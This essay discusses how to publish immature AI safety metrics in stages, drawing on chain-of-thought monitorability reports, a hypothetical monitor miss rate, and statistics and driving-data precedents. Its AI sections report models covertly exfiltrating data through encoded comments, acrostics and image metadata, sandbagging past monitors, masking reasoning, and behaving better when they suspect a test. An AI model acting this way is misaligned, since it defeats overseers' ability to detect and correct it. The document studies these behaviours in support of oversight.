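# Publishing new AI evaluation metrics in stages, from description to reliable figures

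## What it means to publish a metric in stages

Staged publication means releasing a new measurement before anyone has settled how far to trust it. The publisher first describes the measurement in words, then gives figures to a few qualified readers, then publishes figures marked as provisional, and starts a regular series only once the measurement has proved reliable. Statistical offices and health services already introduce new measures in a similar way. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the authorities that oversee them must also decide how far to trust new measurements of risk, usually in less time.

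Suppose a developer runs AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) on its own computers. A second model, the monitor, reads the agents' logs and flags harmful actions. To test the monitor, the safety team plants 200 harmful actions in the logs, and the monitor misses 14 of them, or 7%. Regulators and people whose systems such agents could damage have good reason to want that number. But the team has run the test only once, wrote the harmful actions itself, and has no evidence yet that an agent trying to escape notice would act like the planted examples. These numbers are imaginary, but this kind of test is real. OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen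 internal safety evaluations*.

### How a metric arises

A metric is a defined quantity that describes a model, a safeguard or a developer's activity, such as the monitor's miss rate. The evaluation is the test that produces the metric's value, including its tasks, scoring and set-up. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard evaluations that researchers run on many models. They traced each from a concept to a task that stands in for it, a way of scoring the task, and a claim about the concept. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and an answer scores only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

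The monitor's figure is produced in the same way. The team starts from a loose idea, such as "catches agents doing harm", and turns it into 200 planted actions. It then picks a harness, meaning the software, tools and budget through which a model attempts the tasks. This includes how much of each log the monitor receives and how much computing time it may use. Next, the team decides what counts as a catch, including whether a flag counts if it comes ten minutes after the agent has deleted the file. The team divides 14 by 200 only after making these choices.

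Each of these choices can change the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, warns in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that small differences in how evaluators word a prompt can produce large differences in scores. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Marius Buleandra, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He tested a newer model on data-analysis tasks, and it scored nine points higher than its predecessor, which looked like a real gain in capability. When he read the transcripts, he found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database returns, and this cast doubt on the apparent gain.

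A figure's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. Validity is how far the metric reflects what its makers say it measures. A metric can be reliable without being valid. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example that Anthropic gave in November 2026, of a test that scores a model on how often it refuses questions about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses all of them gets full marks every time the test is repeated, but it fails to support anyone in crisis or direct them to human help. The score is perfectly reliable but a poor measure of safety. The monitor could have the same problem. If the planted actions are cruder than anything a capable agent would try, the team may measure 7% every week and learn almost nothing about its agents.

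A metric's validity also depends on what its scores are used to claim. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but see more difficulty in treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. Claims about an agent's "success" can be similarly unclear. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates success into whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. How well a single evaluator tracks each of these may vary widely.

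So a metric is immature only in relation to a particular use, when nobody has yet shown that it is both reliable and valid enough for the decision that will be based on it. The 7% figure may already be good enough for the developer to conclude that its monitor needs work, but it is far from good enough for ranking that monitor against a competitor's.

### What the publisher can stage

Precision is the most obvious thing to vary from stage to stage. The developer can write that its monitor misses some harmful actions, mostly slow ones spread over many steps. More precisely, it can write that the monitor misses fewer than one in eight, give a range (about 4% to 11% for 200 attempts, accounting only for chance), or report the measured rate of 7%.

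Who receives the information is a separate choice. A developer can give a regulator the exact figure, the planted actions and the logs while giving the public two paragraphs of description. It can also give everyone a rough range without waiting for full precision.

The third choice, which publishers think about least, is what consequences a figure will have. It may only inform readers, or it may trigger extra safeguards, hold back a release or decide whether a developer has met a legal duty. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes developers for publishing dangerous-capability results without explaining why those results indicate safety. These results are precise and public, but nobody has worked out what follows from them.

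An immature metric can support some decisions better than others. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI testing institute, UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute), writes that the science is "too nascent" for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI found no strong evidence in the existing evaluations that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stricter precautions, because the evaluations made the danger at least plausible. These positions are compatible because evidence can justify a precaution, which the developer can later relax, long before it is strong enough to support an assurance that people will act on.

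Moving all three together gives four stages.

| Stage | What the public gets | Who has the figures | What can reasonably rest on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Method, findings in words, degree of confidence | The developer | Questions, further testing, the developer's own precautions |
| Restricted figures | The description, with updates | Named readers, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator | Advice to the developer, additional safeguards |
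| Provisional public figures | Figures marked as under test and open to revision | Everyone | Cautious comparison, with no pass mark |
| Established series | Regular figures from a documented method | Everyone | Thresholds, targets, legal duties |

For the monitor, the team would first publish a page on what harmful actions it planted, which kinds got through and how unsure the team is of the results. It would then give the figures to an outside evaluator, which might also write harmful actions of its own. If the miss rate stayed about the same, the developer could publish a provisional figure, and eventually a figure for every new model. Ideally, the developer would write down beforehand what the metric must achieve before each new stage.

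In practice, developers don't always follow these stages. Gray Swan, an AI security company, went straight to public figures on 1 December 2026, when it launched a tracker with 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of them newly developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) argued that the field needs evidence that others can examine and challenge, which is a fair argument for skipping the quieter stages. For reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8% for the best model to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, over 25 scenarios. A gap that wide would probably remain even with considerable measurement error. It is much less clear whether 25 scenarios can separate the 0.8% from the 4.1% of two Anthropic models.

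Other publishers merge stages without announcing it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a published score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had flagged 11 problems that the model had solved by unintended means. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, and the model still answered 8 correctly. The correction was small and Anthropic disclosed it, but the original score had been provisional even though it was published to two decimal places.

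### Why AI metrics are immature when people first need them

Part of the reason is that models change quickly. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that a report Anthropic issued in August 2026 described the situation on 15 July. The delay seemed long to him, though he would have thought it fine a year earlier. A team that spends six months measuring how well its monitor catches one generation of agents may end up with a reliable figure for agents that the developer has already replaced.

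Evaluations also stop being useful when they saturate, meaning that models score too high for the evaluation to separate them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to watch for saturation especially when testing the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers usually respond by building harder variants or finding new tasks. The replacement then has little track record just when the strongest models most need testing.

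The methods are also young. The Frontier Model Forum writes in its brief on early best practices that "the metrology of AI safety is still relatively immature", metrology being the science of measurement, so researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. The Forum may have an interest in this view, since its members are the companies whose figures are in question and an immature science gives them some latitude, but bodies without that interest agree. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Experts behind the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone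 cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety.

Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When benchmarks defined the concept they measured, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". The sample comes from leading academic conferences up to 2024 and may miss evaluations that companies released without peer review, so it is at best indirect evidence about developers' internal safety tests. Agents add a further difficulty because they call tools, change the systems they work in and adapt to what they find. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's engineers observe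 that the qualities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate.

### Where results appear now

Most readers find safety figures in a system card, the report a developer publishes at a model's release to describe its capabilities, risks and test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) records that most developers of the most advanced models publish such a report. Some call it a model report or a model card.

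Risk reports cover a company's position more broadly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) goes through threats by type, starting with sabotage by the company's own models, and gives the evidence for each claim. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic intends to issue such reports every three to six months and to work towards public outside review.

Outside evaluators can also publish reviews that offer a second opinion on what a figure means without adding new figures. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined one part of the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

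Regulators' files are the least visible place. Developers that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. NAAIMES notes that the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Business Standard and Gray Swan both observe that much testing never reaches regulators and stays inside the companies.

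### Three reasons for withholding a figure

A developer may withhold a figure because it is unreliable, dangerous or commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies from the omission alone, but each reason calls for a different remedy. In the monitor's case, the reasons also apply to different pieces of information.

Unreliability is a reason to hold back the 7% figure, but only temporarily. The developer should test the metric further, publish a description in the meantime, and set a date to reconsider releasing the figure. Either the metric improves, or the developer finds that it cannot be made to work and can report that finding.

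The list of the 14 actions that got through is dangerous to publish because it amounts to instructions for evading the monitor. Further testing does not reduce the danger, because a well-confirmed list is more useful to an attacker than a doubtful one. The remedy is to limit who can read the list and remove the hazardous detail. The miss rate itself may be harmless enough to publish, although a very high one could invite attacks until the developer has repaired the monitor. The Frontier Model Forum raises a related concern about test questions, which can leak into the training data of later models or help someone game the evaluation. It suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest, so that outside experts can judge the test without compromising it. The risk of leaked questions is not a reason to hide the score.

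A developer might consider the number of agents it runs, or what they work on, commercially sensitive. Its fear is that competitors will learn this information, so neither better statistics nor a security clearance removes the objection. The developer can publish the miss rate without the underlying volumes, and let an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement check the full count.

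## Deciding whether to publish before a metric is reliable

The team with the 7% miss rate has to decide whether to publish the figure while still doubting it. Publishing now could mislead people, and waiting could leave them without a warning they need. Which risk is greater depends partly on what the metric measures. A well-documented case is chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a model's written reasoning lets an overseer detect harmful behaviour.

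### A safety property that could disappear

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of intended harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several developers and outside organisations, explains why this can work. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all advanced models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to an earlier layer only through the text the model writes. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning merely because it tends to, which gives a monitor much weaker assurance.

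Developers could lose monitorability unintentionally. They might reward shorter or tidier reasoning, train so heavily on correct answers alone that the reasoning drifts from readable English, or adopt an architecture that reasons internally. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish results in system cards, with methods and limitations, once credible evaluations exist. They left open how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given domain.

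Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Waiting for a fully proven metric would have risked missing the period before the decline.

### What early publication can gain

The simplest argument for publishing early is that nobody can see a decline without knowing where it started. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2025) provided a starting point by proposing two scores, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A second language model assigns both scores, using instructions that the researchers published in full. For example, if a question asks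 for the longest side of a right triangle and a model writes only that the square root of 25 is 5, it gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skipped the earlier steps. If a model answers an English question with complete working in German, it gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

The researchers called their instructions preliminary. Their five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. When they replaced the grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the legibility score of one model, Qwen3 235B, fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models under the original grader. The model that came first on both scores was also a Gemini model, like the grader. The scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking developers. They could still work as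 a baseline, because deliberately garbling the reasoning cut legibility to half the maximum or less, and a drop that large would be noticeable even with a noisy grader.

A developer can compare its models over time without publishing early figures, either by keeping its baseline private or, as OpenAI did for Astra, by testing its old models again. Outsiders often can't retest old models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being under test. It could compare the result only with GPT-5.5, because it had no access to the chain of thought of Astra's closer predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A private baseline is enough for the developer's own decisions, but everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of the trend.

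Early publication also exposes a method to criticism while it is still easy to change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a small example. The version circulated in July 2026 proposed measuring readability by the share of reasoning tokens (the fragments of text that a model handles) classified as human language. By November, the measure had become a legibility score like the one Emmons and colleagues use. Nobody had yet built a series on the old measure, so the change disrupted very little.

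This argument supports publishing the method more strongly than publishing the score. With the grading instructions and some worked examples, anyone critiquing the legibility and coverage scores can find the loophole that Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a model gets full marks for coverage if it works out a multiple-choice answer internally and falsely claims to have guessed. The headline figure of 99% adds nothing to that criticism. Figures are useful for judging how much a flaw matters in practice, and a few outside evaluators may be able to do that before any figures are made public.

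Davies and Bearman also expect disclosure to pressure developers. Most leading developers appear to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices to preserve it without knowing that competitors will do the same. Regular public reporting would give them that assurance and make it embarrassing to let monitorability decline.

Only developers that report their results risk embarrassment, so one that tests thoroughly and announces a decline may look worse than a competitor that never ran the test. This pressure works better when several developers report at the same time and on similar terms, which is hard to arrange while the metric is immature.

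### What early publication can cost

Korbak and colleagues warn against creating "a false sense of safety", and the near-perfect scores from 2025 could easily do so. A legibility score of 99.8% describes how readable a model's reasoning is on hard problems that it solved correctly, when it had no particular reason to hide anything. A reader might take it to mean that a monitor would catch 99.8% of harmful behaviour. Emmons and colleagues say that their metrics might overestimate how monitorable a model is in practice, and do not replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor. The scores could also become less valid as models improve, because they depend on tasks being so hard that the model has to write out its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could complete many more tasks without doing so.

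A score can also improve for a bad reason. In ShadeArena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden side task while doing ordinary work, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, smuggled out the same confidential financial data. Astra usually hid the data in conspicuous encoded comments on a web page, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding the data, so a monitor that saw only the models' actions caught it more often. OpenAI notes that Astra intended to hide the data no less than its predecessor did. A bad score can also be a false alarm. In a test of whether a model asks for consent before acting, OpenAI reviewed the cases the monitor had missed and traced most of them to disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

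A developer can also mislead readers by saying that it monitors its models' reasoning but publishing nothing about how well this works, because readers may assume that it works. OpenAI's explanations also make its odd results usable, and a developer can publish such explanations from the start. But readers need the explanation alongside the figure, and people who copy a score into a comparison table will usually omit the explanation.

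A weak metric can also become hard to change, especially when a regulator mandates it. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A test driver taking over because the software had failed therefore counted the same as one taking over because a crowd was leaving a stadium and the company wanted to be careful.

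Companies' figures were therefore not comparable. Two companies with identical cars could have reported very different numbers because one told its drivers to step in at the first doubt. Ranking companies by these figures would have penalised the cautious one. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*, companies also did not have to report disengagements in operations under deployment permits, which cover service beyond testing. When a company moved cars from testing into service, the count no longer included their driving.

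The state has since dropped the measure, adopting new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The department concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Manufacturers must now report a narrower event, in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Depending on the permit, they must also report collisions, immobilised vehicles, miles travelled and breaches of traffic law, according to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. Some provisions took effect at once and others will follow in phases, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

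The new measure may not solve the problem completely, because someone still has to judge why the driver took over, and the company is usually best placed to do so. Some of the support for the change also came from a wish to spare companies work. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* refers to "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". Replacing the count was also slow. The department opened its wider package of rules for comment in April 2025, amended it twice and adopted it a year later. A company that had published the same count voluntarily, marked as provisional, could have dropped it immediately. California's experience is therefore better evidence against putting a weak number into a regulation than against publishing one.

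Developers may also start working towards the metric at the expense of the property it is meant to measure. This danger, often called Goodhart's law, is serious for chains of thought because training can change them directly. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing the full reasoning to users, partly because developers might then feel pressure to train it to look safe, which would make it much less useful to a monitor. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training objective for a similar reason.

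Keeping a metric private doesn't remove this danger, since a developer can train towards a private score too. Publication mainly gives the developer more reason to do so. Monitorability can also decline when nobody is targeting the score. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning by grading it, yet Astra became much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

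### Fixing the question and leaving the test open

Davies and Bearman propose a compromise for chain-of-thought monitorability. Developers would start reporting on five indicators now, though the proposal mostly does not prescribe how to measure them. The indicators follow a sequence of conditions: the reasoning must be written down, people must be able to read it, it must reflect what the model actually did, the monitor must catch harm, and reading the reasoning must help the monitor do so. If an early condition fails, the later ones matter much less.

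| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Disclosure by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, for qualified third parties | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 to 4, across types of task | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the written reasoning matches the real computation | Partial at all three |
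| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that get past the monitoring system | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Full at all three |

Detection is essentially the miss rate from the monitor example. Uplift shows how much the reasoning helps the monitor. If a monitor misses 7% with the reasoning and 8% without it, there is little reason to protect the reasoning. Architecture matters because a model could keep producing readable text while doing more of its thinking internally.

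Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A tester can plant a hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it, which exposes explanations the model made up afterwards. Changing the written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. If rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning makes the model perform worse, the original wording probably carried hidden content.

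For the audit in the table, Davies and Bearman read the three companies' latest system cards and published research, covering disclosures up to mid-October 2026. "Partial" typically means that a company reported on a single method or subject area, put the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. They conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their table supports a weaker claim, because the precedent for four of the five indicators is only partial reporting, and a company might find the remaining detail expensive or sensitive. A full mark also doesn't mean that a figure is reliable. All three companies report uplift, but they use different tasks, conditions and metrics, so nobody can safely compare their results.

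Davies and Bearman give several reasons for leaving the method open. They scored 21 candidates on criteria including how ready each measurement method was, then consulted about ten researchers on a shortlist. The most substantive advice was to specify the information required and let developers choose the evaluation. Developers can then adopt better tests as they appear. Davies and Bearman also think a fixed benchmark would be easier to game, whereas a developer that artificially improved one indicator while neglecting another would produce visibly inconsistent results.

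This protects against California's mistake, since a bad test can be dropped without changing the whole framework. But a developer that chooses its own test can pick the one its model does best on, and can change tests when the results get worse. The paper itself criticises the lack of standard methods for making independent comparison difficult. Its proposal is also less open than it sounds, because the naturalness indicator names a particular scale and the detection indicator calls for standardised scenarios. The proposal would probably work for following one developer over time, provided that the developer states when it changes its method, but it can't yet support a ranking of developers.

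### What OpenAI's disclosure achieved

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, the day the company announced the model's release, shows what disclosure can do on its own. Part of the evidence concerns controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. For example, testers asked models to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and small letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with that skill could in principle write reasoning that hides its intentions.

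Astra also wrote less and often left out the evidence a monitor would need. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, though Astra was still harder to monitor in some tests. When instructed to, it could deliberately underperform in ways that evaded monitors built to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside ordinary, unrelated text. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, a sensitive monitor with access to both reasoning and actions detected almost all of the sabotage.

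The disclosure brought the scrutiny that supporters of early publication hope for. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* both quoted the sentence about a substantial decrease. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examined how OpenAI ran the tests. Davies and Bearman say that a US senator, Chris Van Hollen, pressed OpenAI's chief executive about the model and called for a risk assessment. They also cite proposals for tracking or preserving monitorability from Redwood Research and from two Google DeepMind researchers, both made within two weeks of the release. Those proposals may already have been in preparation, so it is hard to say how much the disclosure prompted them.

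OpenAI released Astra despite weaker monitoring, arguing that the release was justified because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This evidence is relevant but weaker than it appears, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, OpenAI had to identify those tasks by reading the chain of thought, which had just become less informative.

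OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It also promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is well aligned, but it did not state the limit. Outsiders received the detailed results on the day of the announcement, too late for their criticism to affect the decision. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability. One release can't settle that, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have treated the next model if it had said nothing. But it suggests that a warning meant to influence a release has to reach someone with power over it before it happens.

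### What to ask before publishing

Before choosing a stage, a developer or regulator should name the decision that the metric is meant to inform. If nobody can name one, there is little reason to publish the figure early. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. That decision requires a test that consistently separates two versions of the same model, which an immature metric may already do. Deciding that a chain-of-thought monitor can be the main protection against sabotage requires much more, because the developer would need to know how often the monitor fails against a model that is trying to evade it.

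The decision also depends on which error would do more harm. If Astra's decline had turned out to be a flaw in the tests, OpenAI would have spent money on extra monitoring and taken some undeserved criticism. If OpenAI had wrongly reported that nothing had changed, people might have relied on a monitor that was missing sabotage. When the harms are that unequal, a developer should publish a worrying result on weaker evidence than a reassuring one. But people learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, and even one false alarm could lead a developer to give up a safeguard that still worked. Regulators should also be wary of a developer that never finds the evidence strong enough to publish.

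Finally, a description might serve as well as the number. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary, reported Astra's decline without giving any figures for it, and the sentence that journalists quoted from the system card contained none either. Words were enough to alert the public, but they are less helpful for judging the size of a decline. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging compared to past models", and nobody could tell from that phrase whether Gemini had declined more or less than Astra. Figures would not settle that comparison either while the companies use different tests. For comparing one company's models, though, a rise from 16.1% to 60.9% is far more informative than "substantially higher". The team with the 7% miss rate has no earlier result to compare it with, so for now the team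 would lose little by publishing only a description.

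## How official statistics and health care try out new measures

Public bodies that measure employment or the quality of medical care often need figures before they have finished testing them, and some have written procedures for publishing them early. In Britain, a public body can release a figure it is still testing as "official statistics in development", which were called "experimental statistics" until September 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) issues the guidance on using the label.

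### Britain's "in development" label

OSR's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) describes the label as temporary and meant for figures that the producer already believes are useful. A new method usually starts as research. OSR encourages producers to publish their findings at that point, but the findings do not count as official statistics. To earn the label, the figures must be "a meaningful estimate of the subject being measured". If they are not, OSR expects the producer to publish them as research or stop. By that standard, the 7% miss rate would still be research, because nobody knows whether the planted actions resemble what a real agent would do.

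A producer that uses the label should open each release by explaining the methods, the quality of the figures and how users can take part in the testing. It should also publish a plan that covers who is doing the work, why the statistic is needed, what criteria the statistic has to meet and when the trial should end. A trial may last months or several years, and the producer can revise the plan if it does so openly.

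The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces Britain's main economic figures, says it publishes this early so that users can help judge the figures and get used to a new method before it replaces the old one. It also thinks the figures can be useful in the meantime if people understand what they are.

The producer alone decides when to apply or drop the label, with guidance from its senior statistician. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Publishing official statistics in development* (2019), the Office for Statistics Regulation will discuss a case but has no formal role in the decision. The producer should consider whether the methods have held up in varied conditions, whether coverage is wide enough and whether users find the figures credible.

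According to OSR's *Deciding when to stop using the label*, a trial ends when the producer either publishes the figures as ordinary official statistics or stops producing them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the producer continues the trial and explains how much more testing is needed. But OSR adds that producers should not use the label indefinitely. They also should not use it to signal that figures are poor, as some have done.

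A British producer can declare its own trial over. It can then ask OSR to check the statistics against OSR's Code of Practice and accredit them, which gives them the highest standing. Only OSR can grant or remove accreditation.

### How the Labour Force Survey lost its standing

The Labour Force Survey (LFS) is the household survey behind the UK's employment and unemployment rates. In April to June 2013, 47.9% of eligible households responded. The rate fell to 21.0% in the same months of 2022 and 14.6% in 2023, according to OSR's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics* (2023). The pandemic had worsened the decline by ending home visits. Renters and people born abroad were less likely than others to take part by telephone.

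ONS tried to correct for this by weighting, which means counting each respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person. Weighting works only if the renters who answer resemble the renters who don't. A small sample also makes the results more volatile. In July 2023, ONS removed the extra households it had added during the pandemic, and the sample shrank further.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) withheld the Labour Force Survey estimates due in October 2023. It announced a substitute on 23 October and published it the next day as experimental statistics. ONS took the survey estimates for April to June, the last it still trusted, and updated them using growth rates from other records. It used tax records for employment and the count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits for unemployment. For example, if the survey had put employment at 30 million and the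 number of employees on payrolls then grew by 0.1%, the new estimate would be 30.03 million.

In November 2023, the Office for Statistics Regulation removed the Labour Force Survey's accreditation. The House of Commons Library records that when the Office for National Statistics resumed publishing the survey's data in February 2024, it labelled them "in development", which returned a widely used series to trial status.

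ONS then rebuilt the survey with home visits, larger incentives for respondents, more interviewers and a bigger sample. The response rate was lowest, at 12.7%, in July to September 2023, according to OSR's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026). ONS (2026) reported that the rate in Great Britain was 25.1% by January to March 2026, excluding households whose answers ONS had filled in from earlier interviews.

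The number of responses recovered much more than the response rate because ONS was approaching more households. The UK dataset for early 2026 held 80,078 responses, including imputed ones, only 3,984 fewer than in late 2019 (ONS, 2026). The margins of error for employment had returned to their old width. But a larger sample reduces chance error without necessarily being more representative, and respondents were still older than before the pandemic. In the terms used for AI metrics, the survey had regained much of its reliability, though its validity was harder to establish.

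The survey's present status is confusing because its label improved while its accreditation status worsened, and a reader who saw only one change would get the wrong impression. On 11 August 2026, McKeown and Woolford (2026), in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, told OSR that ONS would drop the "in development" label and publish the figures as ordinary official statistics. They cited the recovery in responses, and said ONS would not ask for accreditation again because it intends to replace the survey. In reply, Humpherson, in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, changed the accreditation from "suspended" to "cancelled" and stressed that this did not reflect concerns about quality.

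Humpherson's decision covered 20 sets of statistics, including figures on adult smoking and the Welsh language, because they all drew on the LFS or a linked survey. AI developers could face the same problem if several base their safety claims on one benchmark that turns out to be faulty.

### Whether the trials caught faults

ONS has been developing the replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, since before the crisis. It first aimed to publish the survey's headline figures in September 2023, then in March 2024. In its recovery plan, ONS (2023) called the early results promising because 39% of households responded to the first interview, compared with 30% for the old survey.

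The new survey nevertheless failed its first readiness assessment in July 2026. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) lists unresolved issues with industry and occupation data, consistency across the UK and the detailed household statistics that many users need. ONS is also holding back research figures from the survey until the effects of recent design changes are clear. It plans another full assessment in July 2027 and, if that goes well, a switch to the new survey in November 2027.

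This is fairly good evidence for testing before release. If ONS had made the response rate its only condition for switching to the new survey, it might have switched years too early. However, the delay has meant running both surveys, which strains the quality of each, and in May 2026 a staffing error left the old one short of telephone interviewers. ONS estimated the effect by repeatedly simulating a similar loss of interviews in earlier data, and the headline rates rarely moved by more than 0.1 percentage points. A second method, which removed about 4,000 filled-in records and reweighted the rest, moved the employment rate by 0.18 points. ONS judged the effect on the headline rates minimal.

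*Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, September 2026) describes an attempt to measure bias in the Labour Force Survey (LFS) by linking its responses to tax records. The method would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, four times the fall in employment that ONS (2025) reported for the summer of 2025. The "in development" label on the early 2024 figures was therefore probably justified.

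But the same method would also lower the employment rate at the pandemic's peak and raise it between 2022 and 2024, while making little difference in 2025. The survey was accredited until November 2023, so for much of that time readers were probably getting biased figures with the regulator's full endorsement. A measure can become unreliable long after it passes its trial. McKeown and Ayoubkhani call their work proof of concept and do not claim to have found the true employment rate, so the size of the bias remains uncertain. They also found that the method changed unemployment much less, which suggests that a single label for a whole release may be too crude.

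### Whether readers noticed the labels

OSR's 2023 review is the most direct evidence on this. It found that the charts and data tables clearly labelled the figures as experimental, but users lacked an explanation of what they could and couldn't do with them. Some were unsure how ONS had produced the new estimates, or thought the estimates might be a permanent improvement to the survey. The fullest description of the method was in a blog post that the main release did not link to.

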